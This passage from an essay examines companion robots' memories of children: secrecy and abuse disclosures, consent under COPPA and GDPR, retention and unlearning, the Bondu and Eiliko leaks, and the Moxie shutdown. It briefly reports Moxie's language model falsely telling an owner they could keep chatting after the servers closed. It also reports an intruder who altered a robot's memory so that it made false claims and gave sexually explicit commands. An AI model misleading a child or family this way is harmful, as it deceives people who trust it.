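Children tell robots things they might keep from adults. *Child-Robot Interaction* (American Scientist, 2020) cites a 2016 study by Cindy Bethel of Mississippi State University and colleagues in which children were more likely to report bullying to a robot interviewer than to a human one. In an earlier experiment, Bethel and colleagues found that preschool children were about as willing to share a secret with a robot as with an adult.

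The children in these experiments barely knew the robot, and the adult was usually a stranger too, so the results don't show that Ana would rather confide in a robot than in her father. They also don't show that children understood where their words would go. Robots may appeal to children partly because they seem unable to tell anyone. That is nearly true of the robot whose memory is wiped every night, but it is false when parents can read the robot's record.

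### Disclosures of abuse

No robot should promise a child complete secrecy, because she may reveal that somebody is hurting her. *American Scientist* suggests that a robot could alert a parent, guardian or social worker, and notes that in some places a company holding this information may be legally required to report it. But alerting a parent could be dangerous if that parent is the abuser.

COPPA deals poorly with a child who tells the robot something about her parent. It lets a company collect a child's name and contact details without parental consent to protect her safety, but still requires reasonable efforts to notify a parent. It also gives parents a right to review the information collected from their child, with no exception for what she has said about them. The general comment and the EDPB both recognise that a child can use preventive or counselling services without a parent's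 consent. A robot that connects a child to such a service should therefore keep that conversation out of the family's record.

Software that detects disclosures of abuse would also raise many false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 children each have one conversation a day with a robot, and that the software wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. It would raise about 365 false alarms a year. If 100 of the children disclose real abuse that year and the software catches 90 of them, only 90 of the 455 alarms, or about one in five, would be genuine. These numbers are invented, but abuse disclosures are rare enough among everyday conversations that many alarms would be false even with accurate software. A trained person should therefore review each alarm before anybody contacts the family or the authorities, unless the child is in immediate danger. The robot itself shouldn't question the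 child, because its questions could distort what the child remembers.

### Ana asks for a secret

Ana is twelve. One evening she tells the robot, "Don't tell Mum and Dad," and is about to explain that she has been skipping swimming practice because the other girls laugh at her.

Before she goes on, the robot should tell her that it won't bring the matter up with her parents, but that it would get help if she were in serious danger. If the family lives in the United States, it should add that her parents can ask to see what the company has stored. Promising "this stays between us" would be the kind of deception that Danaher regards as betrayal.

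The robot could also offer not to store the conversation. FTC staff guidance says that if a parent asks for information after a company has deleted it, the company may reply that it no longer has any. So in the United States, a robot can most reliably keep a twelve-year-old's secret by not storing it. But then the robot couldn't ask Ana next week whether the girls had stopped. She is old enough to make that choice about swimming practice. The offer would be a bad idea for a four-year-old, who can't judge which secrets are dangerous.

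Suppose her mother then asks the robot whether something is wrong with Ana. The robot shouldn't lie, but if it said "you should ask her" only when Ana had a secret, that answer would give the secret away. It should therefore give the same answer every time, and her parents should know from the start that it will.

Her parents may object that they are responsible for her and can't help with a problem they don't know about. This is a serious objection, and the robot should encourage Ana to tell one of them. But parents have never had a transcript of what their daughter says to her best friend, and secret monitoring might not tell them much. In a 2000 study of Swedish 14-year-olds, the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr found that parents' knowledge of their children's lives came mainly from what the children chose to tell them.

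If Ana's secret is that a man she met online wants photographs of her, the robot must involve an adult, even if she objects. The hardest cases fall between this and a harmless secret. For example, Ana might say that she has nearly stopped eating. The robot could tell her that an adult needs to know and let her choose whom to tell first, but it should take further action if she tells no one.

### Parents make other lasting choices too

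A parent might reasonably ask why consenting to a robot's memories of a child needs special rules. Parents choose a child's name, language, religion and school without having to renew those choices every few years, and some of the effects last much longer than a robot's memories are likely to last.

Parents often have to choose for a child, because she needs a name and a first language long before she can choose them herself. With a robot's memory, the family could wait until Ana is old enough to decide, but waiting also has a lasting effect. If nobody records her at four, she can't decide at eighteen to hear how she talked. Her parents may therefore be justified in keeping a record for her, much as they might open a savings account in her name.

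The comparison also shows the limits of parents' permission. Parents who open a savings account don't authorise the bank to spend the money however it later chooses, and the child eventually takes control of the account. Parents who choose a school can visit it and move their child if it goes badly, but they can't see what a company learns from her conversations with a robot. So the objection supports proxy consent to keeping memories for Ana's benefit, but not to uses her parents can't foresee or to control that continues after she can decide for herself.

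### Asking again at set ages

The obvious remedy is to renew consent as the child grows. The EDPB recommends refreshing consent at suitable intervals but doesn't say how long they should be. For Ana, the robot's maker might ask for her assent at seven, give her a say at twelve over what her parents can see, ask for her own consent at the legal age, and give her full control at eighteen. Fixed ages are crude, but they ensure that somebody asks, and they stop a company from putting off the question because the answer might cost it money.

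The child must be able to understand the question. A seven-year-old could be asked, "May the robot still tell stories about when you were little?" At thirteen, she should see examples of what the robot has stored and be able to keep some memories and refuse others. Asking "Do you agree to the updated terms?" is inadequate, because almost any teenager who wants to keep talking to the robot would say yes. Her consent is hardly free if the only alternative to accepting everything is a robot that no longer knows her. The robot shouldn't ask the question itself, because she might say yes to avoid hurting it.

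People stop reading a form they see every month, so the company shouldn't ask the child to renew consent too often. Asking at a few fixed ages, and again whenever the company wants to use the memories for something new, would probably work better than an annual reminder. The child should be able to change her answer at any time.

If she doesn't answer, the European default lets the robot and the company keep using the old memories, while automatic deletion could destroy something she would have wanted. A third option is to seal those memories for a limited time, so that neither the robot nor the company can use them until she decides. The robot would then know only what she had told it since her birthday. She could reopen the rest at any time before the deadline, and by then would have some idea whether she missed it.

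## Keeping, deleting and forgetting a family's data

Sealing Ana's memories until she decides about them means the company must keep them until then. Under both American and European law, a company may keep personal data only while it needs them for the purpose it collected them for, and must then delete them. This rule works well for an online shoe shop, which needs a customer's address until the shoes have arrived and the time for returns has passed. But people buy a robot with a long memory so that it will remember, and that purpose has no natural end. If Ana's robot needs a record today that she calls her night lamp "the guard", it will need that record just as much in ten years.

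### The legal limits

COPPA's current *Data retention and deletion requirements*, published in the eCFR, let a company keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which the company collected it, and never indefinitely. The company must also publish a written policy that states those purposes, its business need for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it.

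Several organisations asked for exceptions while the FTC was drafting this text (Federal Register, 2025). kidSAFE, which certifies children's online services, wanted to allow indefinite retention where parents have bought a lifetime subscription. Epic Games and the think tank CIPL wanted to allow it for data such as game scores, messages and content children had made. The FTC refused, but accepted that a company may keep data for a set time after a child last uses the service or a subscription ends, if the company has a business need and its policy explains this.

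That concession could matter a great deal for a companion robot. If the policy promises deletion two years after last use, the two years don't begin while Ana still talks to the robot, so the company could keep data from her whole childhood without claiming the right to keep it forever. Whether the FTC would accept this reading is unclear. The rule also sets no maximum retention period. Keller and Heckman, a law firm, notes that FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson had raised this as a concern, and thinks the required timeframe appears to address it. But a policy could name a timeframe of sixty years. That would be hard to defend for usage logs, but it is roughly how long customers are paying for the robot to remember a childhood.

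In Europe, Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have a company erase their data. It applies, for instance, when the company no longer needs the data, when someone withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for using the data, or when the company collected the data by offering an online service directly to a child. According to a recital, one of the explanatory notes before the articles, the right is especially relevant to people who consented as children without fully understanding the risks, and they can still use it as adults. The company normally has a month to respond and may refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim.

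COPPA gives Ana nothing comparable. The eCFR text gives her parents, not her, the right to order deletion, so at eighteen she can't use it to remove what she said at six. California and some other states give adults a general right to have companies delete data collected from them.

### The recordings Amazon kept

In the best-known American case on keeping children's voices, the US government sued Amazon in 2023 over Alexa, the voice assistant in its smart speakers. According to the FTC, more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and Amazon had set the system to keep their recordings forever. The government alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, it erased the audio but kept written transcripts linked to the child's account. For at least a year, 30,000 employees had access to users' recordings, though many did not need them for their work.

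Amazon paid a $25 million penalty under a settlement that also required it to delete children's inactive accounts and barred it from creating or improving products with data that customers had asked it to delete. Amazon denied breaking the law. ZDNET reports that Amazon said it had kept children's recordings to improve Alexa's speech recognition, because children speak differently from adults. Better recognition does benefit children, as the soft toy that misheard a sad three-year-old shows. But that doesn't explain why Amazon needed transcripts tied to a particular child after a parent had asked it to delete them.

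Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the Justice Department's announcement that COPPA doesn't let companies keep children's data forever "for any reason". Taken literally, that makes a robot memory without a deletion date illegal in the United States, at least for what the robot heard before the child turned 13. But the Alexa case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on that reading. A companion robot would also use a child's questions from years ago to talk with her today, which Alexa didn't do, so its maker would have a better reason than Amazon had to keep them.

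Regulators acting against robot makers have so far focused more on how companies collect data than on how long they keep it. In September 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable toy robots. The agency had accused Apitor of letting another company collect children's locations through Apitor's app without parental consent. No regulator seems to have decided yet how long a robot may keep conversations that it still uses.

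### What leaked in 2026

Bondu sells a talking soft toy. In January 2026 two security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could log in to the company's administration page. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) reports that they could read every transcript of a child's conversations with the toy. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that more than 50,000 chat logs were exposed. The page also showed children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, the names of their relatives, and the goals their parents had set for them.

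Bondu took the page down ten minutes after receiving the full report, and found no sign that anyone except the researchers had used it. The company had also been deleting audio recordings automatically after a set period, which Thacker praises. But it kept the exposed profiles and conversations because the toy's software put them into the prompt, where they served, in effect, as the toy's memory.

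In February two US senators wrote to Miko, another maker of AI toys. Their staff had found thousands of audio files of the toy's replies in a public database, according to 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026). The files contained only the toy's side of the conversations, but its replies often included the child's name and details of the conversation. A robot that repeats what it remembers can therefore reveal a child's secrets even if nobody has kept a recording of the child.

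A much larger exposure became public in October, when the news site The Verge found that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the entire active fleet of Eiliko robots, made by Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that the data included more than 31,000 profiles of children. The 68,000 robots averaged about 190 conversations each, so their histories were still short compared with a childhood.

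Energize Lab's software had also inferred what its users were like. One profile described a 52-year-old woman as kind and hardworking, but isolated and distrustful of her family. Azdoufal could search everyone's conversations by keyword, and a search for "suicide" brought up passages from people asking about death. A reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, during which the robot said, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

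Azdoufal could also change the robot's memory remotely. After one change, the robot called the reporter Martha and claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, but after a later change it gave sexually explicit commands. According to Azdoufal, an attacker could have done this to the whole fleet at once. If a child trusts the robot's account of her past, changing its memories could harm her more than stealing them.

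Wiping the robot every night would have removed most of the 13 million conversations before anyone could find them. It wouldn't have protected the reporter, whose words were exposed the same day. An intruder who returned every day could still have collected everything.

Researchers or Senate staff found these exposures, and it is unclear whether criminals found any of them too. The problem extends beyond toys. Fortune (2026) reported that Azdoufal had gained access earlier in the year to nearly 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners in 24 countries, including live camera feeds and floor plans. The security firm IOActive (2026) tested three consumer robots and found that none had the basic protections it had recommended for robots nine years earlier.

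### How the risk builds up

A small yearly risk becomes large if a company keeps data for long enough. If the chance of a leak is p each year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one leak in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance of a leak in any one year, is 2 percent, the chance of getting through 18 years without a leak is 0.98 to the 18th power, or about 0.70. That leaves about a 30 percent chance of at least one leak. The 2 percent is invented, and the real figure might be lower for a careful company or much higher for a careless one.

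| Yearly chance of a leak | At least one leak in 18 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 9 percent | 14 percent |
| 2 percent | 30 percent | 45 percent |
| 5 percent | 60 percent | 79 percent |

These percentages are the same whether the robot remembers or not, since a leak can also happen at a company that keeps only one day's data. The difference is in how much gets out. A leak in the first year exposes one year of Ana's life, but a leak in the eighteenth exposes eighteen. At 2 percent a year, the expected amount over 18 years is

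0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + 18) = 0.02 × 171 ≈ 3.4 years of conversations

If the company deleted everything older than a year, the robot could still remember the past year, but each leak would expose at most one year of data. The expected exposure would fall by about nine tenths, to 0.02 × 18 = 0.36 years. With a nightly wipe, it would be 0.36 days. These estimates are rough because they count a conversation twice if it leaks twice and treat a day at age four the same as a day at age fourteen. They suggest that a retention limit can protect a family even if the company's security never improves.

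### Following a deletion request

Suppose Ana's parents ask the robot's maker to delete what she said about being scared of the dark. To comply, the maker has to remove it from the recordings, extracted facts, logs and model weights, and each requires a different process.

The recording should be the easiest to remove, but an outside speech-recognition service may have a copy, and the company's backups may have others. After the Amazon case, the FTC advised companies to delete data from backups and separate databases too. A company can make this easier by encrypting each family's data with a separate key. When it destroys a family's key, every encrypted copy of that family's data becomes unreadable, wherever it is stored.

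Extracted facts are harder to find because they change form. The system may have turned Ana's sentence into "Ana is afraid of the dark", and later merged that into a summary such as "bedtimes have been difficult since the move". A search for her words would miss the summary. The embedding, the list of numbers used for searching, must also be deleted. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University reconstructed 92 percent of short texts exactly from their embeddings alone.

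The system can find every trace only if it records which entries came from which conversation. Ueno proposes something like this for private words, with each word carrying a history of who suggested it, how its meaning changed and whether the user has since retired it. With such links, deleting the confession could also remove every note that depends on it. But the company would have to delete these histories too, because the history of why Ana calls her lamp "the guard" would have to mention that she was afraid.

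If a company keeps the usage logs and removes only Ana's name, her family may still be identifiable, because anyone who knows the household's habits can recognize it from the times its robot wakes up. A company has some reason to keep recent logs, since it can use them to check whether an intruder has been in the system. Bondu used its logs to check who had opened the exposed page.

Data is hardest to delete from a model's weights. In training, a program shows the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If Ana's sentence was among the texts, it shifted a very large number of weights by tiny amounts. The company can't simply subtract those shifts afterward, because the program calculated every later shift from weights that her sentence had already changed.

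The only sure way to remove a person's sentence from a trained model is to train the model again without it, which is very expensive for a large model. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published a cheaper method, which divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. With 100 parts, deleting the sentence requires retraining only one of the 100 models. But a model trained on a hundredth of the data is usually worse, and the company has to divide the data this way before anyone asks for deletion.

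Other methods adjust the finished model until it no longer produces the unwanted text, but it is difficult to show that the information has gone. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models treated this way. Models adjusted by methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept, on average, 21 percent of what they were meant to lose, and 83 percent after the researchers compressed them by storing each weight less precisely. Makers often compress models this way to fit them on small devices, so a fact removed in the data centre could reappear in the robot.

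In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training text from the language model GPT-2, including people's contact details. One sentence among billions will usually leave no recoverable trace, but models memorise repeated text more readily, and a child may tell a robot every night that they are afraid of the dark.

The law is unsettled here. COPPA counts information as deleted if nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business, and a company could argue that this is true of a sentence absorbed into a model's weights. The EDPB took a stricter view in a December 2024 opinion, which said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge how likely it is that someone could extract the data. American regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy models. In 2022 an FTC settlement required WW, formerly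 Weight Watchers, to delete any algorithms built with children's data that an app had collected without parental consent. But that was a remedy for unlawful collection, and it might not help a family that consented and later changed its mind.

The simplest solution is to avoid training a shared model on families' conversations. If the robot needs to adapt to Ana's way of speaking, the maker can store the adaptation in a small separate file of weights for her household and delete the file on request.

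### Forgetting by design

Deletion happens when a person asks for it, and it should be complete. Designers of memory systems use "forgetting" to mean that memories automatically fade or shrink into summaries over time. A robot might need both. Ana's parents won't think to ask the company to delete a remark about a wobbly tooth, but nobody needs the robot to bring it up five years later.

In 2011 the roboticist Patricia Vargas and colleagues proposed an "ethical memory model" for artificial companions, meaning robots or screen characters that record their users and use the data later. They examined its implications using three major ethical theories. In a related 2009 model by Vargas, Wan Ching Ho, Mei Yii Lim and others, a companion would keep events that matter to the user or to its own tasks, and forget the details of events that are ethically sensitive or of little lasting value by turning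 them into generalisations. For example, it might replace "Ana's father shouted at her on Tuesday because she spilled the milk" with "mornings are sometimes tense".

This helps a family because the robot can still be gentle at breakfast but can't bring up a particular quarrel. If the father had hit Ana, however, the same rule would replace the evidence with a remark about tense mornings. Neither article could test this on a real childhood, because no robot had memories of one.

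A simpler approach lets time and use decide. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported learning lists of nonsense syllables and measuring how quickly they slipped away. Some memory systems borrow a formula based on that work:

R = e^(−t/S)

Here R is how well the memory is retained, from 1 (fully) to 0 (not at all), t is the time since its last use, and S is its strength. Ueno mentions MemoryBank, which uses this formula, as a way for AI companions to reinforce and forget what they know about a user. MemoryBank gives a new memory a strength of 1. Each time it recalls the memory, it adds 1 to S and resets t to 0.

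Suppose t is measured in days, and the robot hears Ana's grandmother tell her something important in hospital. If the robot hears it only once and doesn't use the memory for three days, R falls to e^(−3), or about 0.05, so the memory is almost lost. If the robot has mentioned Ana's fear of the dark every evening for a year, that memory has a strength of 366 and takes about 1,096 days, or three years, to fade to the same level once the robot stops mentioning it. If the fear began when she was four, the robot would still have a trace of it when she is eight and a friend stays the night.

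Like Kim's scoring formula, this one gives more weight to whatever the robot happened to repeat. The original formula was about nonsense syllables, which had no personal value to anyone. Families also tend to remember what they repeat, to some extent, but they remember things that happened only once too. A designer could let the family mark memories that shouldn't fade, and could set a time limit on memories of a child's fears that applies however often the robot repeats them.

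A faded memory may still be stored, as in Kim's database. A leak would then expose it as fully as yesterday's conversation, so the system should delete a memory once R falls below some level. The robot would also deceive Ana if it told her it had forgotten something still on the company's server.

Forgetting everything that nobody uses would also erase recordings that parents often value, like a four-year-old explaining where the moon goes in the morning. A summary ("Ana was interested in the moon") leaves out nearly everything they would want to hear. So the company may need to offer the recording to the family before deleting it from its own servers.

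### Ana at eighteen

On her eighteenth birthday, Ana asks the company to delete the robot's memories of her childhood. She is moving out and doesn't want a machine in her parents' living room to keep a record of what she was like at seven. Her parents want to keep the memories of birthdays and holidays. Her brother says the memories are of his childhood too, and that his robot will have very few left if the company deletes every one that includes her.

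Some of what Ana wants deleted is easy to identify. The company should erase what she told the robot alone in her room and the profile the software has built of her, including its guesses about her moods and abilities. Neither concerns anyone else enough to justify keeping it. The company shouldn't offer her parents copies, since that would give them secrets they had never heard. A remark her father made about his boss while Ana hummed in the background is mainly his. The disagreement is about events like a birthday party, where everyone spoke and has a claim.

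| Possible settlement | What happens to the party | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ana decides | The company erases it | Her family loses part of its own past |
| Anyone who was there can keep it | It stays in the robot and on the server | Ana can never get out of the record |
| Each person removes their own words | The party remains without Ana's voice | The others' replies reveal much of what she said |
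| The robot keeps a summary that omits her | "There was a party in March" | It misrepresents what happened |
| The family takes a copy, and the robot and company erase theirs | The recording moves to the family's own drive | The robot can't talk about the party, and Ana has to trust her family |

Moving the recording out of the robot seems the best of these options. Ana mostly fears a robot that can search her childhood and act on it, and a company that can analyse or leak it. Her parents mainly want to watch the party again, which they can do without the robot remembering it. If the family keeps the recording themselves, it becomes an ordinary home video, and families have lived with those for decades.

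European law appears to lead in the same direction, perhaps by accident. Ana has a strong claim under Article 17 to have the company delete her data, but the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so her parents could probably keep a copy at home. They might not be allowed to publish it, though. In 2020 a Dutch court ordered a grandmother to remove pictures of her grandchildren from Facebook and Pinterest, because their mother hadn't agreed and the exemption didn't clearly cover pictures that strangers might see. In the United States the outcome would depend on the state and on whether her parents were willing to request deletion for her.

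A copy also helps if Ana comes to regret the deletion, since at forty she may wish she could hear herself at four. Before the company erases her private conversations, it could give her a copy on a drive, so that she can change her mind without the company keeping anything. It should offer the copy once, in neutral words, and should not mention her dead grandmother to make her hesitate.

Some recordings should fall outside this bargain. If one shows Ana's father hitting her, neither his wish to erase it nor her brother's wish to avoid trouble should decide what happens to it. Ana should get a copy, and the company may have to keep another if a court case is likely. If her parents treasure a video of her having a humiliating tantrum, her wish to delete it has more weight than it would for a video of a party, because the tantrum video is mostly about her.

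Ana's brother still has reason to complain, because his robot no longer has a record of the raft they built when he was nine, but he can tell it the story again. The company shouldn't stop him, any more than it could stop him from writing the story in a diary, though it shouldn't use what he says to rebuild a profile of Ana. The robot would then store the story as her brother's account, and if Ana remembers the raft differently, it would have no recording that contradicts her.

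## The power of the company that holds the memories

Every possible answer to Ana's request for deletion depended on the robot's maker still existing when she turned eighteen and doing as the family asked, and neither is certain. The maker runs the servers, writes the software and sets the price, so it has the power to worsen the family's position at will, even in years when it treats them well.

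In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit explains why power matters even when it isn't used. He imagines a slave whose kind master never interferes. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree, because the slave does everything with the master's permission and has to keep the master's favor. He calls this domination, which means that one party can interfere in another's choices as it pleases and nothing forces it to respect the other's interests.

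Suppose Ana's family have had their robot for ten years. The maker can raise the price, change the robot's character, pass on what the robot has heard or switch it off. The family are free to get rid of the robot, but they can't escape the maker's decisions without giving up ten years of stored history. If no law or competitor restrains the maker, it dominates them in this part of their lives, even if it has never done anything they minded.

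Much depends on that "if". A café that doubles its prices doesn't dominate its customers, because they can go next door. An electricity company could cut off a family's power, but regulators limit when it may do so. Robot makers also have reputations to protect, but reputation matters less to a company that is about to close. And if this family switched to another company, it would lose the history its robot holds.

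Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, have objected that unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that somebody is likely to use it. That seems reasonable over a short period. Over twenty years, though, a robot's maker may get new managers, new owners and new debts, and it is hard to predict how well it will then treat the family. So even someone who cares only about likely interference has reason to ask what the maker could do.

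It has four main levers, and the comparison with a robot whose memory is wiped every night shows how far each depends on memory.

| Lever | Robot that remembers | Nightly-wiped robot |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The maker can charge for access to the history | The family has no stored history to lose |
| Changes to behaviour | An update can alter the robot's manner and its use of old memories | An update can alter its manner |
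| Sale or sharing of data | A buyer could get a whole childhood | A buyer could get a day |
| End of service | The child loses the robot and its record of her | The child loses the robot |

### What a family would pay to keep its history

Suppose Ana's family would pay up to $600 to keep its stored history instead of starting again with a new robot. If a rival offers a robot that is otherwise just as good, the maker of their current robot can charge up to $600 more than the rival before the family gains anything by switching. Over a two-year subscription, that is $25 a month.

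Now suppose the family can export the history and load it into the rival's robot, and that this saves $500 of its value. Switching then costs them only the remaining $100, so the maker's margin falls to $100, or about $4 a month. In general,

largest extra charge = value of the history − value that an export saves

Exported transcripts are better than nothing, but they might not be enough for a new robot to work out why Ana calls her lamp "the guard". European law gives people a right to take their data elsewhere. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020), a study of voice assistants, counts that right as progress but points out that reliance on the cloud can still make it impossible to move on.

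Economists call the family's loss a switching cost, and their standard reason not to worry too much about it is that the family gets its money back in advance through a lower price. If makers expect to earn an extra $600 from every settled family, they will compete for new families by selling the robot for less, perhaps at a loss, much as printer makers sell cheap printers and make their money on ink. But this protects Ana's parents only if they can work out, when she is four, what the robot's memories will be worth to them when she is fourteen. Even then, the discount only compensates them for the maker's later power and doesn't reduce it.

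The history also becomes more valuable over time. After a month it may be worth $20 to the family. The maker's margin is therefore smallest while the parents are still choosing a robot, and largest when losing it would upset Ana most.

I have found no way around inventing the $600, since families have never had to put a price on a robot's memories.

The closest evidence comes from the children's robot Moxie. When it was about to shut down, some parents proposed subscription fees "far above" anything its maker had considered, according to the company's chief executive in Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'*. They were trying to save the whole robot, not only its memories, and they never had to pay those fees. Still, a parent with a crying child is in a poor position to bargain. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, warns that the features of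 AI toys that make children emotionally dependent also keep their parents paying.

### Changing a companion overnight

A maker can also harm a family by changing the robot. With a new language model, the robot might use the same old entry about Ana's fear of the dark but respond briskly where it used to be gentle. Ana might feel that her robot was gone, even though nothing was missing from the database. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that people can experience such an update as the loss of a beloved companion.

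In February 2023, the maker of the chatbot app Replika removed erotic role-play. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to minors. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". In March, after loud protests, the company restored the old version for users who had signed up before February. But the company made both decisions and could have removed the feature again the next day, so it still dominated its users in Pettit's sense.

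The feature was sexual and meant for adults, so the case is quite different from Ana's. A company can also have good reasons to change a companion, especially when children use it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues think the chatbot company Character.AI was right to bar under-18s from open-ended chat, although several users called the ban "absolute hell". A maker that couldn't update a family robot couldn't fix its security holes or tactless replies after the sale.

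The same researchers also studied how relationships with AI companions end more generally. They collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums, of which 307,717 still had readable text. In a random sample of 500 readable posts, one in ten discussed an ending or a disruptive change, which suggests about 31,000 such posts in total. The researchers then used a language model to find candidate posts to analyse.

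People who saw their companion as more human tended to grieve more intensely. Those who thought a change could be undone often got stuck trying repeatedly to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. This doesn't prove that choosing to leave makes the loss easier, since people who leave may already have lost interest, and people who post in such forums probably care more than most. But the repeated attempts to fix things are worrying for a child like Ana, who may keep trying to get her old robot back if the one on her shelf looks the same and knows her name.

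### The end of Moxie

Embodied, a Californian start-up led by the roboticist Paolo Pirjanian, launched Moxie in 2020 for children aged about 5 to 10. The blue robot was 15 inches tall and had an animated face. It recognised people by their faces and voices, according to heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*. Fortune (2021) reported that the first robots cost nearly $1,500, plus a subscription of around $40 a month after the first year. The price later fell to $799. Embodied counted more than 4 million conversations between Moxie and children.

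When Moxie launched, its maker said that 90 percent of the processing took place on the robot, according to Ackerman in *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. That may well have been true, but Moxie came to rely on a language model in the cloud for its conversations, and without it the robot couldn't do what families had bought it for. The share of processing done on a robot is therefore a poor guide to whether it can keep working after its maker closes.

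In early December 2024, Embodied told its customers that it was closing and that the service would probably end within days, after which its robots would no longer talk. Pirjanian said that a key investor had backed out of expected funding at the last minute. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* reported that customers would generally get no refund, though other reports mentioned possible refunds for purchases in the previous 30 days. AppleInsider reported that repairs and warranties would end too, and that customers on payment plans still owed the rest.

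Embodied also supplied a letter to help parents explain the news to their children. It was written as if from the "Global Robotics Lab", the imaginary institute that had sent Moxie into the world in the robot's back story. Keeping up the story may have been kind to a five-year-old, but it left parents to decide whether to mention the company's money problems. CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* describes a video in which a father gently tells his daughter that the company has run out of money, that somebody might buy it, and that she should play with Moxie as much as she can in the meantime.

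Moxie's own replies could add to the confusion. In another video, described by Popular Science, an owner named Heather asked whether to keep the robot on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie said it liked the idea, because "that way we can keep chatting". This was false, and a small child might have believed it. The language model presumably produced this reply without a script, but Embodied knew owners would ask such questions and could have prepared an honest answer.

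Sara Harrison returned to the shutdown in August 2026, in an article for *MIT Technology Review* about robots as therapy for autistic and other neurodivergent children. Longreads (2026) summarises the article and reprints a passage from it. Harrison found promising research on practising social skills with robots, but asks whether the approach works and what happens to the data. In the passage on Moxie, a child in a TikTok video wails, "I don't want her to leave." One parent wrote that their autistic child was devastated, and another hoped for a couple of days to say goodbye. Moxie's makers had hoped to help children like these with their feelings, but parents had very little time to help them cope with the shutdown.

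A program called OpenMoxie could keep the robot working by letting owners run a server for it at home. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, describe it as Embodied's project in one place and as a community-led one in another. They consider it a poor remedy because it arrived at the last minute, came with little support and required technical skills that most families don't have. A new server also couldn't bring back any history that existed only on the old ones.

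Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, analysed Embodied's public statements and owners' online reactions. They point out that makers of social robots often plan a child's first meeting with the robot carefully but give far less thought to the goodbye. Embodied had no structured way to end the relationship, so parents had to handle the feelings, the technology and the explanations on their own. Online reactions probably exaggerate how upset the average family was, but the criticism of Embodied's planning doesn't depend on that.

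Retiring a companion robot properly would also mean deciding what happens to its memories. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) includes this decision in its account of how to retire a robot that has adapted to someone, along with support for people who have grown attached to it. The maker has to choose which data and learned models to delete and which to archive, and whatever it keeps remains a risk to the family's privacy.

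### Should the service have had to continue?

Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video made from four clips of children distressed by the shutdown, then asked whether the service should be required to continue. Nearly as many participants supported the requirement as opposed it, and a substantial share were unsure.

Supporters mostly thought Moxie should have been able to work without its maker. One found it "insane" that someone had programmed a children's companion to more or less simulate death. Opponents asked who would pay for a bankrupt company's servers. Others thought the attachment was unhealthy anyway, or that children have to learn to face loss.

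Participants blamed the company most often, but many also blamed parents, developers, marketers or the government. Democrats tended to say that the company had failed and wanted the government to step in. Republicans more often said that parents shouldn't have let their children become so dependent, and preferred solutions such as a monthly fee of $10. Participants with children suggested practical help, such as a counsellor or a gradual phase-out, whereas those without were more likely to ask why anyone had bought the robot.

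A survey of 72 people can't show what Americans think, and the comparisons between parties rest on even smaller groups. The participants also watched clips of other people's children and had no shared history with Moxie to lose. But the researchers had chosen the clips because they showed distress, which should have made people more likely to support keeping the service going. Many still opposed it or couldn't decide, which suggests that the objections are strong.

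### Endings that took longer

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that nothing in ordinary life resembles the loss of an artificial companion when its maker ends the service. The separation is complete and affects all users at once, with no announcement, illness or gradual loss of contact to prepare them and no chance of a reunion. A child who cries over a robot may also get less sympathy than one whose hamster has died, because other people may not recognise the grief as real.

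This is not true of every shutdown. People also die suddenly in accidents, and even Moxie's owners had a few days' notice. Users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023, organised digital funerals. In 2019, the household robot Jibo told its owners that its servers would soon be turned off and that it had enjoyed their time together, then performed a last dance.

Sony stopped making its first robot dogs in 2006 and stopped repairing them in 2014, but they didn't need a server, so each dog kept working until a part wore out. Former Sony engineers continued to repair them with parts from other dogs, and a Buddhist temple in Japan held funerals for the dogs that supplied the parts. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites these ceremonies as evidence that ending support for a companion can hurt people. The ceremonies are also evidence that owners had time to prepare, other owners to talk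 to and a ritual for saying goodbye. The newer Aibo depends partly on Sony's cloud, so its owners couldn't count on losing it so gradually.

### A family's memories as an asset

The consent rules described earlier limit what a company may do with a child's data while it is in business. If the company fails, its creditors want anything that can be sold, which can include its data about customers.

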